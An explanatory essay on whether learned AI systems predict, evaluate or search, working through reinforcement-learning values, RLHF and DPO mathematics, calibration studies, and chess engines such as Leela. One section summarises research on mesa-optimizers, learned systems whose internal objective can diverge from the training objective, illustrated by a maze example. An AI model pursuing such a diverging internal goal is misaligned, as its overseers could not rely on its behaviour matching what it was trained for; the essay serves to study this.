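# Do learned AI systems predict outputs or evaluate them?

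## Three descriptions of the same output

A chess network takes in a position and outputs a move. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, takes in a text and outputs the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Engineers set up such a network with a very large number of adjustable parameters, then run a training procedure that changes the parameters until the outputs do well by some measure. The engineers don't write the rule that leads from input to output, and training doesn't explain how the finished network works. Researchers describe it in three different ways.

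On the *predictor description*, the outputs are estimates of what some process will produce, such as a human writer's next word, a strong player's next move, or the system's own next action. On the *evaluator description*, the network computes how good each option is, and these scores determine the output. On the *search description*, the network generates several candidates, scores them and outputs one that scores well. All three can fit the same behaviour, but they imply different things about how the system will behave in situations unlike its training and whether the network contains anything that could be called a goal. This is why the question keeps coming up in AI safety research.

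### Policies, values and logits

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards. A *policy* is the rule, possibly random, that a system uses to turn its input into an output or action. For example, suppose a board game without draws gives a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and a player is in a position that allows three moves, A, B and C. The player's policy here is to play A with probability 0.7, B with 0.2 and C with 0.1. It wins 60% of its games after A, 47% after B and 40% after C.

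Those winning chances are the *Q-values* of the moves. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines a Q-value as the expected future reward from taking a given action in a situation and then following the policy. The *value* of the situation is the expected reward before the player has moved, so it is the average of the Q-values weighted by the policy: 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.47 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.554. Subtracting this from a move's Q-value gives the move's *advantage*, which is +0.046 for A, −0.084 for B and −0.154 for C. The policy-weighted average of the advantages is always zero, so an advantage measures how much better or worse a move is than the player's own usual play.

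A *logit* is the raw number a network gives each option before a fixed formula turns these numbers into probabilities that sum to 1. An option with a higher logit gets a higher probability. The formula does not require logits to be related to reward.

### Three programs that agree

Three programs play this game, and all of them play A, B and C with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

The table program looks the position up in a table of past games and copies the frequencies with which players chose each move. The scoring program stores, for each position, estimates of the winning chance after each move, which its makers fitted to old results. Here the estimates are 0.60, 0.47 and 0.40. The program multiplies them by ten to get logits of 6, 4.7 and 4, and the formula turns these into 0.71, 0.19 and 0.10. The playout program stores nothing about particular positions. It tries each move, plays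 the game to the end a hundred times with quick replies for both sides, checks every end position against the rule for winning, and counts 60, 47 and 40 wins. It then converts wins into probabilities exactly as the scoring program does. If the three programs agree, to one decimal place, on every position in the record, nobody can tell them apart by watching them play recorded positions.

Now the organisers reverse the rule for winning, so the side that used to win loses. The table program still plays A seven times in ten, although A is now the worst move, and it will keep doing so until someone collects new games. The playout program needs only the new rule in the routine that checks end positions. The same playouts then count as 40, 53 and 60 wins, and the probabilities become 0.08, 0.30 and 0.61.

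The scoring program computes scores and uses them to choose its move, yet it plays A as often as the table program does because its scores summarise games played under the old rule. A programmer could get the new probabilities immediately by replacing every estimate *x* with 1 − *x*. A similar change works on the table. Taking the reciprocals of the frequencies and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.09, 0.30 and 0.61. This works only because the frequencies in this example follow from winning chances, whereas a real table also records fashions and blunders. Still, anyone can rewrite a set of probabilities as a set of scores, so merely being able to do so is very weak evidence that a program evaluates anything.

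### What each description commits its holder to

Anyone who describes a system as a predictor has to name the process its outputs estimate, and the outputs can then be right or wrong about that process. If the process is the play of club members, a good predictor gives high probability to the mistakes they make. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* gives nearly the strongest version of this view. It claims that language models have no utility or reward function, that it is "just prediction all the way down", and that an action is a belief that becomes more likely to be true when the system holds it.

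The evaluator description requires the network to contain quantities that represent how good the options are, and the output to depend on them, so that raising an option's score makes that option more likely. It does not require the network to compute the scores anew or to look ahead. The search description also requires the network to represent more than one candidate and compare them before producing an output.

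These descriptions overlap. A system that searches also evaluates. The predictor description is about what the output estimates, while the search description is about how the network arrives at it. A network could predict a grandmaster's move by searching for good moves, much as the grandmaster does. Evidence of search is therefore not by itself evidence against prediction, and the two sides in some of these disputes disagree less than they seem to.

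### The training target and the computation

The *training target* is the quantity that training pushes an output to match or to raise. In the first and longest stage of a language model's training, the target is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. Introductions to these models usually describe them by this target. For instance, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a large language model as a machine that predicts the next token.

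Calling a language model "just a next-token predictor" describes its training target correctly, but two papers dispute the word "just". *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) grants that the training objective justifies calling the models predictors. But a reductionist could go further and call them number crunchers. If that description leaves out something true, the paper argues, "just next-token predictors" may also leave something out. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) calls it an error to infer the finished system's limits from the objective of its first training stage. Later training on instructions and human ratings changes the probabilities, and once engineers connect a model to tools and feed the results back in, next-token prediction can serve as a policy for choosing actions. The paper's example is GeneGPT, a language model with access to genomics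 databases, which scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. That gain came from the tools, so it reflects the whole system and gives little information about what the network computes.

*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves that if a test could distinguish a model's longer passages from real ones, one could use that test to lower the model's error on single next tokens. A model that has minimised this error therefore produces longer text that no such test can distinguish from the training text. This means that minimising error one token ahead can require structure that spans many tokens. The theorem constrains the model's outputs but does not establish whether a network produces them by planning or in some other way.

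On the other side, *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) argues that the target affects the finished system. It works out what problem a language model has to solve, given its training task, training text and architecture, and predicts from this where the model will do badly. It also finds the model's successes more impressive when the model is seen as a statistical next-word predictor. Decoding rot-13, a cipher that shifts each letter thirteen places, is remarkable for such a system, even if it does so imperfectly. Both positions can be true, because a target can shape a system's errors without determining the steps of its computation.

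Training can also turn one kind of computation into another. For example, engineers could run the playout program on a million positions and train the scoring program to match its results. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) formally defines such cases. A model internalizes a slower process if it is faster on every input and its average error over a given distribution of inputs is within a small margin of the slower process's error. Because the condition concerns averages, the two may disagree on individual inputs, and the definition doesn't limit how much they differ outside that distribution.

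*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* generalises the same contrast. A direct optimizer computes each response when it is needed, as the playout program does. An amortised optimizer applies a mapping learned from earlier solutions, which takes more computation in training but much less per decision. Given enough computing time, a direct optimizer can produce behaviour quite unlike anything it did before, while an amortised optimizer's performance in new situations is limited by how well its mapping generalises. Many game programs combine the two. For example, AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, uses learned policies and values to guide an explicit search.

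### Three senses of "predict"

Part of the disagreement is over what "predict" means. People use it to mean that training pushed a network's outputs to match data, that a system gives the probability of an event, or that a system represents some future fact, such as the position four moves from now or the last word of a line of verse.

A system can do any of these without the others. The playout program represents future positions but was not fitted to data. The scoring program gives the probability of a win without representing any later position. A chatbot trained on human ratings still outputs a probability for every token, though this later training did not push those probabilities to match a text. Also, not every probability a system outputs is a forecast. When a program plays A with probability 0.7, that number may only set how often it randomly chooses A.

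A value is also a prediction, because it is the expected reward. Murphy calls computing a value function the "prediction problem" and finding the best policy the "control problem". So the scoring program predicts too. Its 0.60 is a forecast of the game's result after move A, while the table's 0.7 is a forecast of which move a player will make. The program uses its forecasts to compare moves, and the table directly outputs the move it forecasts. On this view, the dispute between predictor and evaluator is about what a network predicts and how it uses the prediction.

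### What counts as search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known account of when a learned system searches. It calls a system an optimizer if the system searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". This definition depends on internal structure, not input-output behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because the search was run by the person who designed it and not by the cap. Philosophers who follow Daniel Dennett would resist this definition, since they hold that a description is justified by how well it predicts behaviour.

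When training produces a network that is an optimizer in this sense, Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below". The base objective is the criterion used in training, and the mesa-objective is the criterion the network uses in its own search. They distinguish both from the behavioural objective, which an observer would infer from the system's behaviour. Even an object that does no search, such as a bottle cap, has a behavioural objective. In their toy example, a system is trained to run mazes that contain only red doors and is rewarded for reaching a door. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in training. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, a system with the first objective would go to a door, while a system with the second would go to a red object. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) presents the idea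 in much the same form and adds that the same thing can happen in next-word prediction.

Abram Demski argues in *Selection vs Control* that the definition captures only half of what people mean by optimization. In *selection*, a process can produce any candidate, get feedback on it and try again, and only the final pick matters. In *control*, a process has one run. A heat-seeking missile, for example, flies a single path, and each correction changes what it can do next. The definition covers selection but not control, so it leaves out thermostats, plants and probably missiles, even a missile that keeps a simple model of where its target is. A chess program does both, because every move counts in the game and the program picks each one by searching. Demski does not claim to have found a sharp line between the two. One candidate is that only the end result matters in selection, while every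 step matters in control, but this fails for biological evolution, which selects without ever producing a final result. Demski ends the essay suspecting that the two words name ways of analysing a system more than types of system.

Others doubt that anyone can apply the definition to a real network. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* points out that, read literally, it might cover sparse linear regression, a standard statistical method, and attention, the operation by which a language model scans the earlier tokens and reweights them. The scoring program raises the same worry, because it runs through three moves and favours the one with the highest stored score, and it is unclear whether that counts as searching. The essay predicts something messier than a textbook algorithm. A grandmaster with one second to move relies on heuristics shaped by years of explicit calculation, without calculating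 in that second. The essay also cites AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, which has an Elo rating of 3055 even without its tree search, above the best human players. It notes that this strength doesn't prove there is internal search, because good heuristics would look the same from outside.

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* treats search as a matter of degree: the more candidates a process evaluates before returning the best, the more search-like it is. In the comments, one reader preferred to define search as any general method that takes a problem and returns a plan that does well on it. Another replied that this definition would include lookup tables. The essay also disputes a main reason for expecting search. Hubinger and colleagues argued that training favours compact solutions, and that a search procedure is a compact way to encode a complicated policy. The essay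 responds that training fixes the amount of computation and only weakly favours short programs, so searching uses up computation that could run a better policy directly. It makes an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomised mazes.

Neither argument can settle what a particular network does, but we can check whether it searches. A network that searches represents more than one candidate, compares them, and would produce a different output if the comparison had gone differently.

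### Probes, interventions and new conditions

To check this, researchers often start with a *probe*, a small model trained to read a quantity, such as the chance of winning, off a network's internal activity. They record the activity on many positions and fit the probe to it. If the probe also succeeds on positions it wasn't trained on, the activity carries that information. A comment under *Clarifying mesa-optimization* describes a 2022 experiment by Akyürek and colleagues on a transformer, the standard design for language models, that solved regression problems from examples in its input. They trained a probe to recover the true regression weights from the transformer's activity. The probe worked to some extent, apparently better on later layers, and the commenter infers that the network refines an estimate step by step.

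That is a fair guess, but a network can encode a quantity without using it. Suppose the table program also calculated the winning chance after each move and wrote it to a file that the rest of the program never opens. A probe would read off 0.60, 0.47 and 0.40 perfectly, but the program would still play A with probability 0.7 if the file were deleted. The probe may also be calculating the winning chances itself, since the activity includes the board position and a large enough probe can work them out from that. Fitting the same probe to the raw board, or to an untrained network, shows how much of its success this explains.

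In an *intervention*, the researcher tests whether a network uses a score by changing the internal activity that seems to encode it and checking whether the output changes. In the scoring program, raising the estimate for B from 0.47 to 0.60 should make A and B equally likely, at about 0.47 each, and leave 0.06 for C. Matching numbers like these would strongly support the evaluator description, but a change in the output alone is weak support, because damage to almost any part of a network changes its output. If the network holds a second copy of the score, altering one copy may do nothing. An artificial change may also push the network into a state that no real input produces.

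Reversing the rule for winning was a test on *new conditions*, and psychologists have long used the same logic on animals. *Investigating habits* describes an experiment in which rats learned to press a lever for a reward. The experimenter then paired the reward with a drug that causes nausea and gave the rats the lever again, this time without rewards, so that they could not learn anything new from pressing. Pressing should drop if it depended on expecting the reward, but not if it was a fixed response to the lever. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed far less, while those that had made 500 hardly changed. Although the two groups had looked alike at the lever, longer training had apparently changed what produced the pressing.

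*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a variant with human participants that separates two kinds of change. People learned two sequences of three stimuli, each sequence followed by a different reward. The experimenters then swapped either the rewards or the third stimuli and, without showing the starting stimuli again, asked people which one they preferred. In the board game, swapping the rewards corresponds to changing the rule for winning, and swapping the third stimuli corresponds to changing how a piece moves. A program that calculates which positions follow from which, but scores end positions from a stored list, would handle the new movement rule and fail on the new rule for winning.

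Such tests need careful interpretation when applied to learned networks. A network may fail because it hasn't learned the new rule, or pass because the rule was already in its training data.

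## A language model tuned on human preferences

The first stage of a chatbot's training, next-token prediction, produces a *base model*. Supervised fine-tuning then trains that model to predict the next token in example conversations. In the last stage, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and training makes the kind of answer they prefer more likely.

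The predictor description suits a base model well because its outputs estimate how often each token follows a given text, and anyone can check those estimates against real text. After RLHF, there is no body of text that the outputs ought to match. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A good predictor of human text would state it about half the time. A chatbot should be able to identify the misconception, but it should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject. The chatbot's probabilities must therefore mean something else. They could be scores expressed as probabilities, or forecasts of some better text that nobody has written.

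### Calibration before and after tuning

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events to which it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Multiple-choice questions make this easy to test on a language model, since the answer is one token and the model gives each of A, B, C and D a probability.

Base models do well on such tests, and Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. Suppose a model is right only 60% of the time when it is 70% confident. Lowering its confidence on those questions would reduce its prediction error, and training should already have made such a simple correction. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no correction of this kind would help. The explanation assumes, plausibly, that training does make these corrections. It also depends on the training target of the first two stages,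 which penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual text. Reward training has a different target, so the argument doesn't establish whether a model will be calibrated afterwards.

Later papers usually cite OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) for the finding that tuning harms calibration. The report describes a model that learned to predict tokens and was then trained further to improve its factuality and behaviour. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares the base and tuned versions of six models that anyone can download, using MMLU, a set of four-option questions from 57 subjects. It sorts the probabilities into ten bins and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size. The tuned figures below are for models in their normal chat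 format.

| Model | Accuracy, base → tuned (%) | Calibration error, base → tuned (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 → 69.1 | 6.6 → 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0 → 79.3 | 5.7 → 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7 → 73.0 | 4.3 → 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4 → 83.2 | 4.0 → 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5 → 58.1 | 6.2 → 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0 → 74.5 | 10.3 → 24.5 |

Every model became more accurate but worse calibrated. Calibration error rose by an average of 15.8 points, of which the chat format accounts for only 2.7.

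These tuned models went through several kinds of training, so we can't tell from the table which kind worsened calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues come closer to isolating the cause by comparing three versions of one model, Mistral 7B. They drew 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. The base version and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were fairly well calibrated, but the version that had also learned from preferences was much worse. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found the worst calibration in a preference-trained model, and further fine-tuning improved it. We would expect this if preference training turns the outputs into something other than estimates of text.

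A tuned model's loss of calibration doesn't prove that it has stopped predicting text, though. Nakkiran and colleagues also found that base models lose their calibration on mathematics when they reason step by step before answering, even though they are still predicting text. On school-level problems, the most common of the 50 answers was almost always right but often had only a weak plurality, so the models were underconfident. Overconfidence in tuned models also has a more mundane explanation. As *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out, most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so training towards them rewards confident guessing.

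Another finding by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues is harder to interpret. When asked whether an answer to a question was correct, tuned models gave "true" a probability about 16 points higher if the answer appeared as their own than if the same answer came from the user. Who wrote an answer shouldn't affect an estimate of whether it is correct, but it might affect a prediction of what the speaker will say next, because speakers tend to stand by what they have said.

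### From rewards to probabilities

One common version of RLHF has a training objective with three terms. The first raises the reward, the second penalises the model for moving away from where it started, and the third mixes in some ordinary next-token training. Only the third trains prediction directly, so Dalvi (2025), in *LLMs Do Not Predict the Next Word*, concludes that a tuned model is an agent choosing tokens as a chess program chooses moves. The first two terms determine what a fully trained model's probabilities would be, but the objective doesn't determine how the network computes them.

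Rewards come from a *reward model*, a network that engineers train on the human comparisons. They usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where r is the reward and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Under this assumption, people choose the higher-reward answer 73% of the time when the rewards differ by 1, and 88% of the time when they differ by 2.

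The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero only when the two are the same. Write x for the prompt, y for an answer, π for the policy in training and π_ref for the reference model, which is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. Training maximises

E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the average is over the policy's own answers and β sets the strength of the penalty. Writing out the divergence turns this into

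−β · E[log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) − r(x,y)/β].

Now define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescaling:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective gives −β · KL(π ‖ π_opt) + β log Z(x). The last term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is smallest when π equals π_opt, so π_opt is the best policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for whole sequences of actions.

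Suppose the reference model gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and β = 1. The factors exp(r) are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, so the products are 0.500, 0.815 and 1.478. Dividing each product by their sum, 2.793, gives the new probabilities 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. The third answer was the least likely and is now the most likely, but the model still gives the worst answer nearly a fifth of the time. Halving β would raise the third answer's probability to 0.80. With no penalty, the best policy would always give the third answer.

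The calculation also runs backwards. Taking logarithms gives

r(x,y) = β log[π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

In the example, the log ratios are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. Each is 1 above the one before, as the rewards were. Someone who knew only the two sets of probabilities and β could recover the differences between the rewards exactly. The tuned model's log probabilities alone would give the wrong differences, 0.49 and 0.59, because they also reflect what the reference model already tended to write.

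### What the probabilities leave out

The output probabilities reflect how the rewards compare, but the rewards themselves cannot be recovered from them. If all three rewards go up by 5, every product grows by the same factor, Z grows by that factor too, and the probabilities remain 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. The same is true if all three go down by 100. A prompt with three excellent answers can therefore produce the same probabilities as a prompt with three terrible ones.

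A similar formula holds for single steps, such as tokens or moves. A *soft-optimal* policy maximises the expected reward plus a bonus for randomness, which is the entropy of its choices multiplied by a constant τ, the temperature. As Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, state it, such a policy satisfies

log π(a|s) = (Q(s,a) − V(s)) / τ,

where s is the situation and a the action. The derivation is the one above with a reference model that treats all actions alike. The best policy is proportional to exp(Q/τ), and V(s) is τ times the logarithm of the sum of these terms over all actions. In words, the log probability of an action is its advantage divided by the temperature.

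This V is a *soft* value, which adds a bonus for randomness to the plain expected reward. The scoring program in the board game multiplied winning chances of 0.60, 0.47 and 0.40 by ten to get logits, so its temperature was 0.1. If we take the winning chances as Q-values, the soft value is 0.634, while the expected reward, the fraction of games the program wins, is about 0.556. The bonus is the difference, about 0.079 when computed from unrounded values. Adding a constant to all the Q-values adds the same constant to V and leaves the policy unchanged, so again the value of the situation can't be recovered from the outputs, however precisely we measure them.

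### Direct preference optimization

The backwards formula has a practical use. Ordinary RLHF trains a reward model and then uses reinforcement learning to tune the language model against it. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both answers belong to the same prompt, so when the formula replaces each reward, the unknown β log Z(x) cancels. What remains is an expression in the probabilities of the language model and the reference model:

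P(people prefer y₁ to y₂) = σ(β log[π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)] − β log[π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)]).

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains the language model so that this expression fits the human choices. It uses no separate reward model, and the training is an ordinary classification problem. Training on a pair raises the log probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other, giving more weight to pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly. In the example above, the log ratios of the third and first answers differ by 2, so the formula gives 88%, the same as the rewards gave. In tests on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as the methods it simplifies.

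The quantity β log(π/π_ref) is the model's *implicit reward*, and the paper's subtitle calls the language model "secretly a reward model". Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, extend this idea from whole answers to individual tokens, with the logits acting as Q-values. Under this reading, searching a DPO-trained model for likely continuations amounts to searching for those with high reward. They report that a simple search, which keeps several partial answers and extends the most likely ones, improved the model's output.

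However, each of these Q-values includes β times the log probability that the reference model gives the token. If the three answers in the example were single tokens that ended the text, their Q-values would be −0.69, −0.20 and 0.39, although their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. The logit is correctly called a score under this definition, but part of it reflects how often people write the token. A token can therefore have a high logit because it leads to a good answer or only because it is common in text.

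Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* that preference training may not learn a reward. In one of their examples, every step in a grid has a reward of −1 and two walkers each take two steps, so both have a total of −2. One walks optimally, and the other ends up four steps worse off than an optimal walker would be. Most people would prefer the first walker, though they would be indifferent if they judged by the total. This suggests that people compare behaviour with the best that was possible. If so, the function that fits their choices approximates the *optimal advantage*, meaning the advantage under the best policy, which is zero for the best action and negative for all others.

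They apply this to the tuning of ChatGPT and similar systems. The usual account treats each reply in a conversation as if nothing came after it, which is an odd assumption for a dialogue. On their account, the same code needs no such assumption, because an advantage already includes later consequences, and picking the action with the highest advantage is optimal. This changes how we should interpret the model's scores, but not what it outputs. Adding a constant to the learned function doesn't affect how well it fits the preferences or which action scores highest. But if someone uses the function as a reward to be added up step by step, a positive constant can make it optimal to continue forever, and a negative one can make it optimal to stop early.

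### The same tuning as inference

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the same formula as prediction, although so far it has seemed to favour the evaluator description. Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by the strength of the evidence and rescales. Here the reference model gives the prior, and exp(r/β) is the strength of the evidence. The three answers have prior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Multiplying these by the evidence for each answer (1, 2.72 and 7.39) and rescaling gives updated probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53.

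The tuned model is easiest to see as a predictor when the preference is yes-or-no, as in Korbak and colleagues' example of a chatbot that must never curse. Suppose the evidence is 1 for clean texts and 0 for the rest, and only the first of the three answers contains a curse. The other two then get 0.6 and 0.4, the same frequencies we would find by sampling from the reference model and discarding every answer that contains a curse. In this case, the tuned model predicts clean text in the ordinary sense. With graded rewards, there is no such set of answers to count. The "evidence" is that the answer is good according to the reward function, and engineers set its weight by choosing β.

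Korbak and colleagues think the inference reading is better. Without the penalty, maximising reward makes a model collapse onto a few high-reward texts, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Other methods that move a model towards a target distribution work well without reinforcement learning. They infer that RLHF succeeds because it approaches the target distribution, not because it maximises reward. I think this is only half convincing. It explains why a model has to stay near the reference, but the reward still helps define the target distribution, so all of this is consistent with an evaluator account. Korbak and colleagues also concede that their view doesn't yet explain some regularities in RLHF experiments, such as reward growing roughly with the square root of the divergence.

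Both readings describe the optimum, which real training may not reach. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which adopts the inference reading, cautions that in practice an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance. One can still compute an implicit reward for a model whose training stopped early, but it may differ from the reward the engineers used.

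### A reward for every policy

A more general objection is that any policy is optimal for some reward, provided the reference model gives some probability to everything the policy outputs. If the reward r is defined as β log(π/π_ref), then exp(r/β) equals π/π_ref, and multiplying by π_ref returns π. For instance, suppose a programming error leaves a model giving our three answers probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. With β = 1, it is the optimal policy for rewards of 0.59, −1.79 and −1.39. The 2024 paper by Rafailov and colleagues states the token version of this result, that every language model is the optimal soft Q-function for some reward, which includes base models that have never received a reward.

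The problem is older than language models. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied how to infer rewards from behaviour and observed that a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann later showed that the same behaviour fits an agent that perfectly maximises a reward, one that perfectly minimises the opposite reward, and a system that simply has those habits. They also argued that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't identify the right one.

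The inference reading has the same weakness, since any policy can also be described as the result of updating the reference model on some evidence. So the formula can't favour one reading over the other. For "the model has learned a reward" to be a claim about a particular network, the implicit reward has to do more than reproduce the probabilities it came from. It could, for example, rank new answers as people would, or give the same score to two answers that mean the same thing.

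### Implicit and explicit reward models

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran such tests on pairs of reward models trained from the same starting language model, with the same human comparisons and the same loss. An *explicit* reward model computes a single number from the network's internal representation of the whole answer. An *implicit* one uses β log(π/π_ref). They measured the fraction of comparisons in which each model ranked the preferred answer above the rejected one, where guessing would score 0.5.

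On general chat data, the explicit models ranked 75.2% of new pairs correctly and the implicit models 64.6%, averaged over six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. When GPT-4.1 had paraphrased the answers or translated them into French or Spanish, the figures fell to 66.5% and 60.2%. The implicit models did better on mathematics and code, which neither kind had trained on, ranking 72.0% of pairs correctly against 62.1% for the explicit models. The paper doesn't explain this advantage. When the training data were mathematical, the implicit models had no clear advantage on unfamiliar subjects, where both kinds were close to chance.

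These results answer part of the triviality objection. The faulty model with probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 also has an implicit reward, but there is no reason to expect that reward to match human preferences. A score of 0.720 on unfamiliar subjects means that preference training changed the probabilities in a way that carries over to new cases.

A smaller experiment shows how limited this can be. The prompts asked whether a model agreed with a statement, and training favoured four answers that expressed agreement over four that expressed disagreement. Both kinds of reward model learned this preference perfectly. On paraphrases of the same answers, the explicit models were still right every time, while the implicit ones had an accuracy of about 0.02. This is far worse than guessing and means they almost always preferred disagreement when the answers were reworded.

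The cause is that an implicit reward rises only when the probability of particular tokens rises, and all possible next tokens share a fixed total probability. Making "yes" more likely therefore takes probability from "sure" in the same position, even though the two mean the same thing. An explicit reward model scores an answer from its internal representation, and answers with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. In a simplified setting with one-token answers and fixed representations, Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model's accuracy never exceeds 0.5 on tokens it hasn't trained on.

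They also tested a rival explanation, that implicit models do worse because they must learn to produce good answers as well as recognise them. The task was to recognise a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network of points that visits each point once and returns to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit models ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, slightly more than the explicit models' 98.0%, yet they never generated a correct route. This is possible because the reward depends on the ratio of the tuned model's probability of writing an answer to the reference model's. If β = 1 and the reference model has a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a correct route, a chance of just under three in a billion gives a reward of 1.

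The evaluator description requires scores that determine the output. Here the scores separate right from wrong almost perfectly, but the output is wrong every time because it also depends on what the reference model was likely to write. I therefore think a tuned chatbot's implicit reward describes how tuning changed the model, partly in terms of wording. It is much weaker evidence that the network computes how good an answer is and then uses the result to produce its output. The network might still do this internally. In the agreement experiment, the representations clearly held a distinction that the output probabilities reversed on new wording. Xu and colleagues also report finding estimates of success inside models' activity, which no calculation on the output probabilities could have established.

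## A chess network trained to predict the result of a search

After preference training, there is no text that a chatbot's probabilities should match. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, is easier to judge because its training gives the network a target output for every position. Leela combines a neural network with a separate search program, which tries out moves and runs the network on the resulting positions. The network's move probabilities predict the result of the search. The search scores positions and uses the scores to pick moves. Researchers have also found look-ahead inside the network itself, before the search begins. Prediction, evaluation and look-ahead therefore each describe some part of Leela, and we can check how those parts relate.

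### Two outputs and an outside search

The network takes in a chess position. Its *policy output* gives every legal move a probability, and its *value output* gives the chances that the player to move will win, draw or lose. The network computes both from the same 15 layers.

The search program uses Monte Carlo tree search, which Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe in detail. It builds a tree of positions that could follow from the current one and keeps three numbers for each move. P is the probability from the policy output, N is the number of times the search has visited the move, and Q is the average evaluation of the positions it reached that way. An evaluation is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. At each position, the search follows the move with the highest

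Q + c · P · √(total visits) / (1 + N),

where c changes only slowly. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second favours moves with a high P that the search has rarely tried. When the search reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once, and the result enters the averages of all the moves that led there. The program scores checkmates and rule-based draws exactly, without the network.

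Suppose moves A, B and C have policy probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. After 100 visits, split 60, 10 and 30, their average values are 0.10, 0.30 and 0.05. With c = 1.5, the formula gives them scores of 0.25, 0.44 and 0.20, so the next visit goes to B. If the averages don't change, B gets all of the next 100 visits, and the counts end at 60, 110 and 30.

Leela trains on games it plays against itself, using search to choose the moves. For each position, training pushes the policy output toward each move's share of the search's visits, and the value output toward the result of the game. In the example, the policy's training target is 0.30, 0.55 and 0.15, so the move that started as the least likely should become the most likely. The policy output predicts the result of a search without running the search. The search itself works by evaluating positions, and nearly all of those evaluations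 come from a Leela network.

Even a perfect forecast of the visit shares would not purely measure how good the moves are, because the shares also depend on the moves' initial probabilities. In the example, B has by far the best average, but A still has 30% of the visits because its high initial probability led the search to visit it often early on. A tuned chatbot's logits similarly combine reward with what the reference model tended to write.

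### A policy that chases its own search

The scheme goes back to AlphaGo Zero. Christiano (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, describes its policy as a function trained to predict the whole program's eventual decision. The program picks each move with 1,600 steps of tree search, and the policy learns to predict that move without searching. A better policy makes the search stronger, so the moves the policy is trained to predict keep changing.

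Christiano saw this as an instance of *capability amplification*, which calls a weak policy many times to reach a better judgement than a single call would give, trains the policy to produce that judgement in one call, and repeats. A question-answering system, for example, could break a question into parts and answer each separately. The approach appealed to him for safety reasons. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, and it isn't clear where to get one that captures what people care about. AlphaGo Zero instead moves towards a fixed point, a policy that the search no longer improves. If a way of improving a policy also kept it aligned with what people want, repeating it might produce a system that is both capable and aligned. Christiano didn't think that tree search towards a simple real-world goal would keep a policy aligned, but hoped that letting it "think longer" might.

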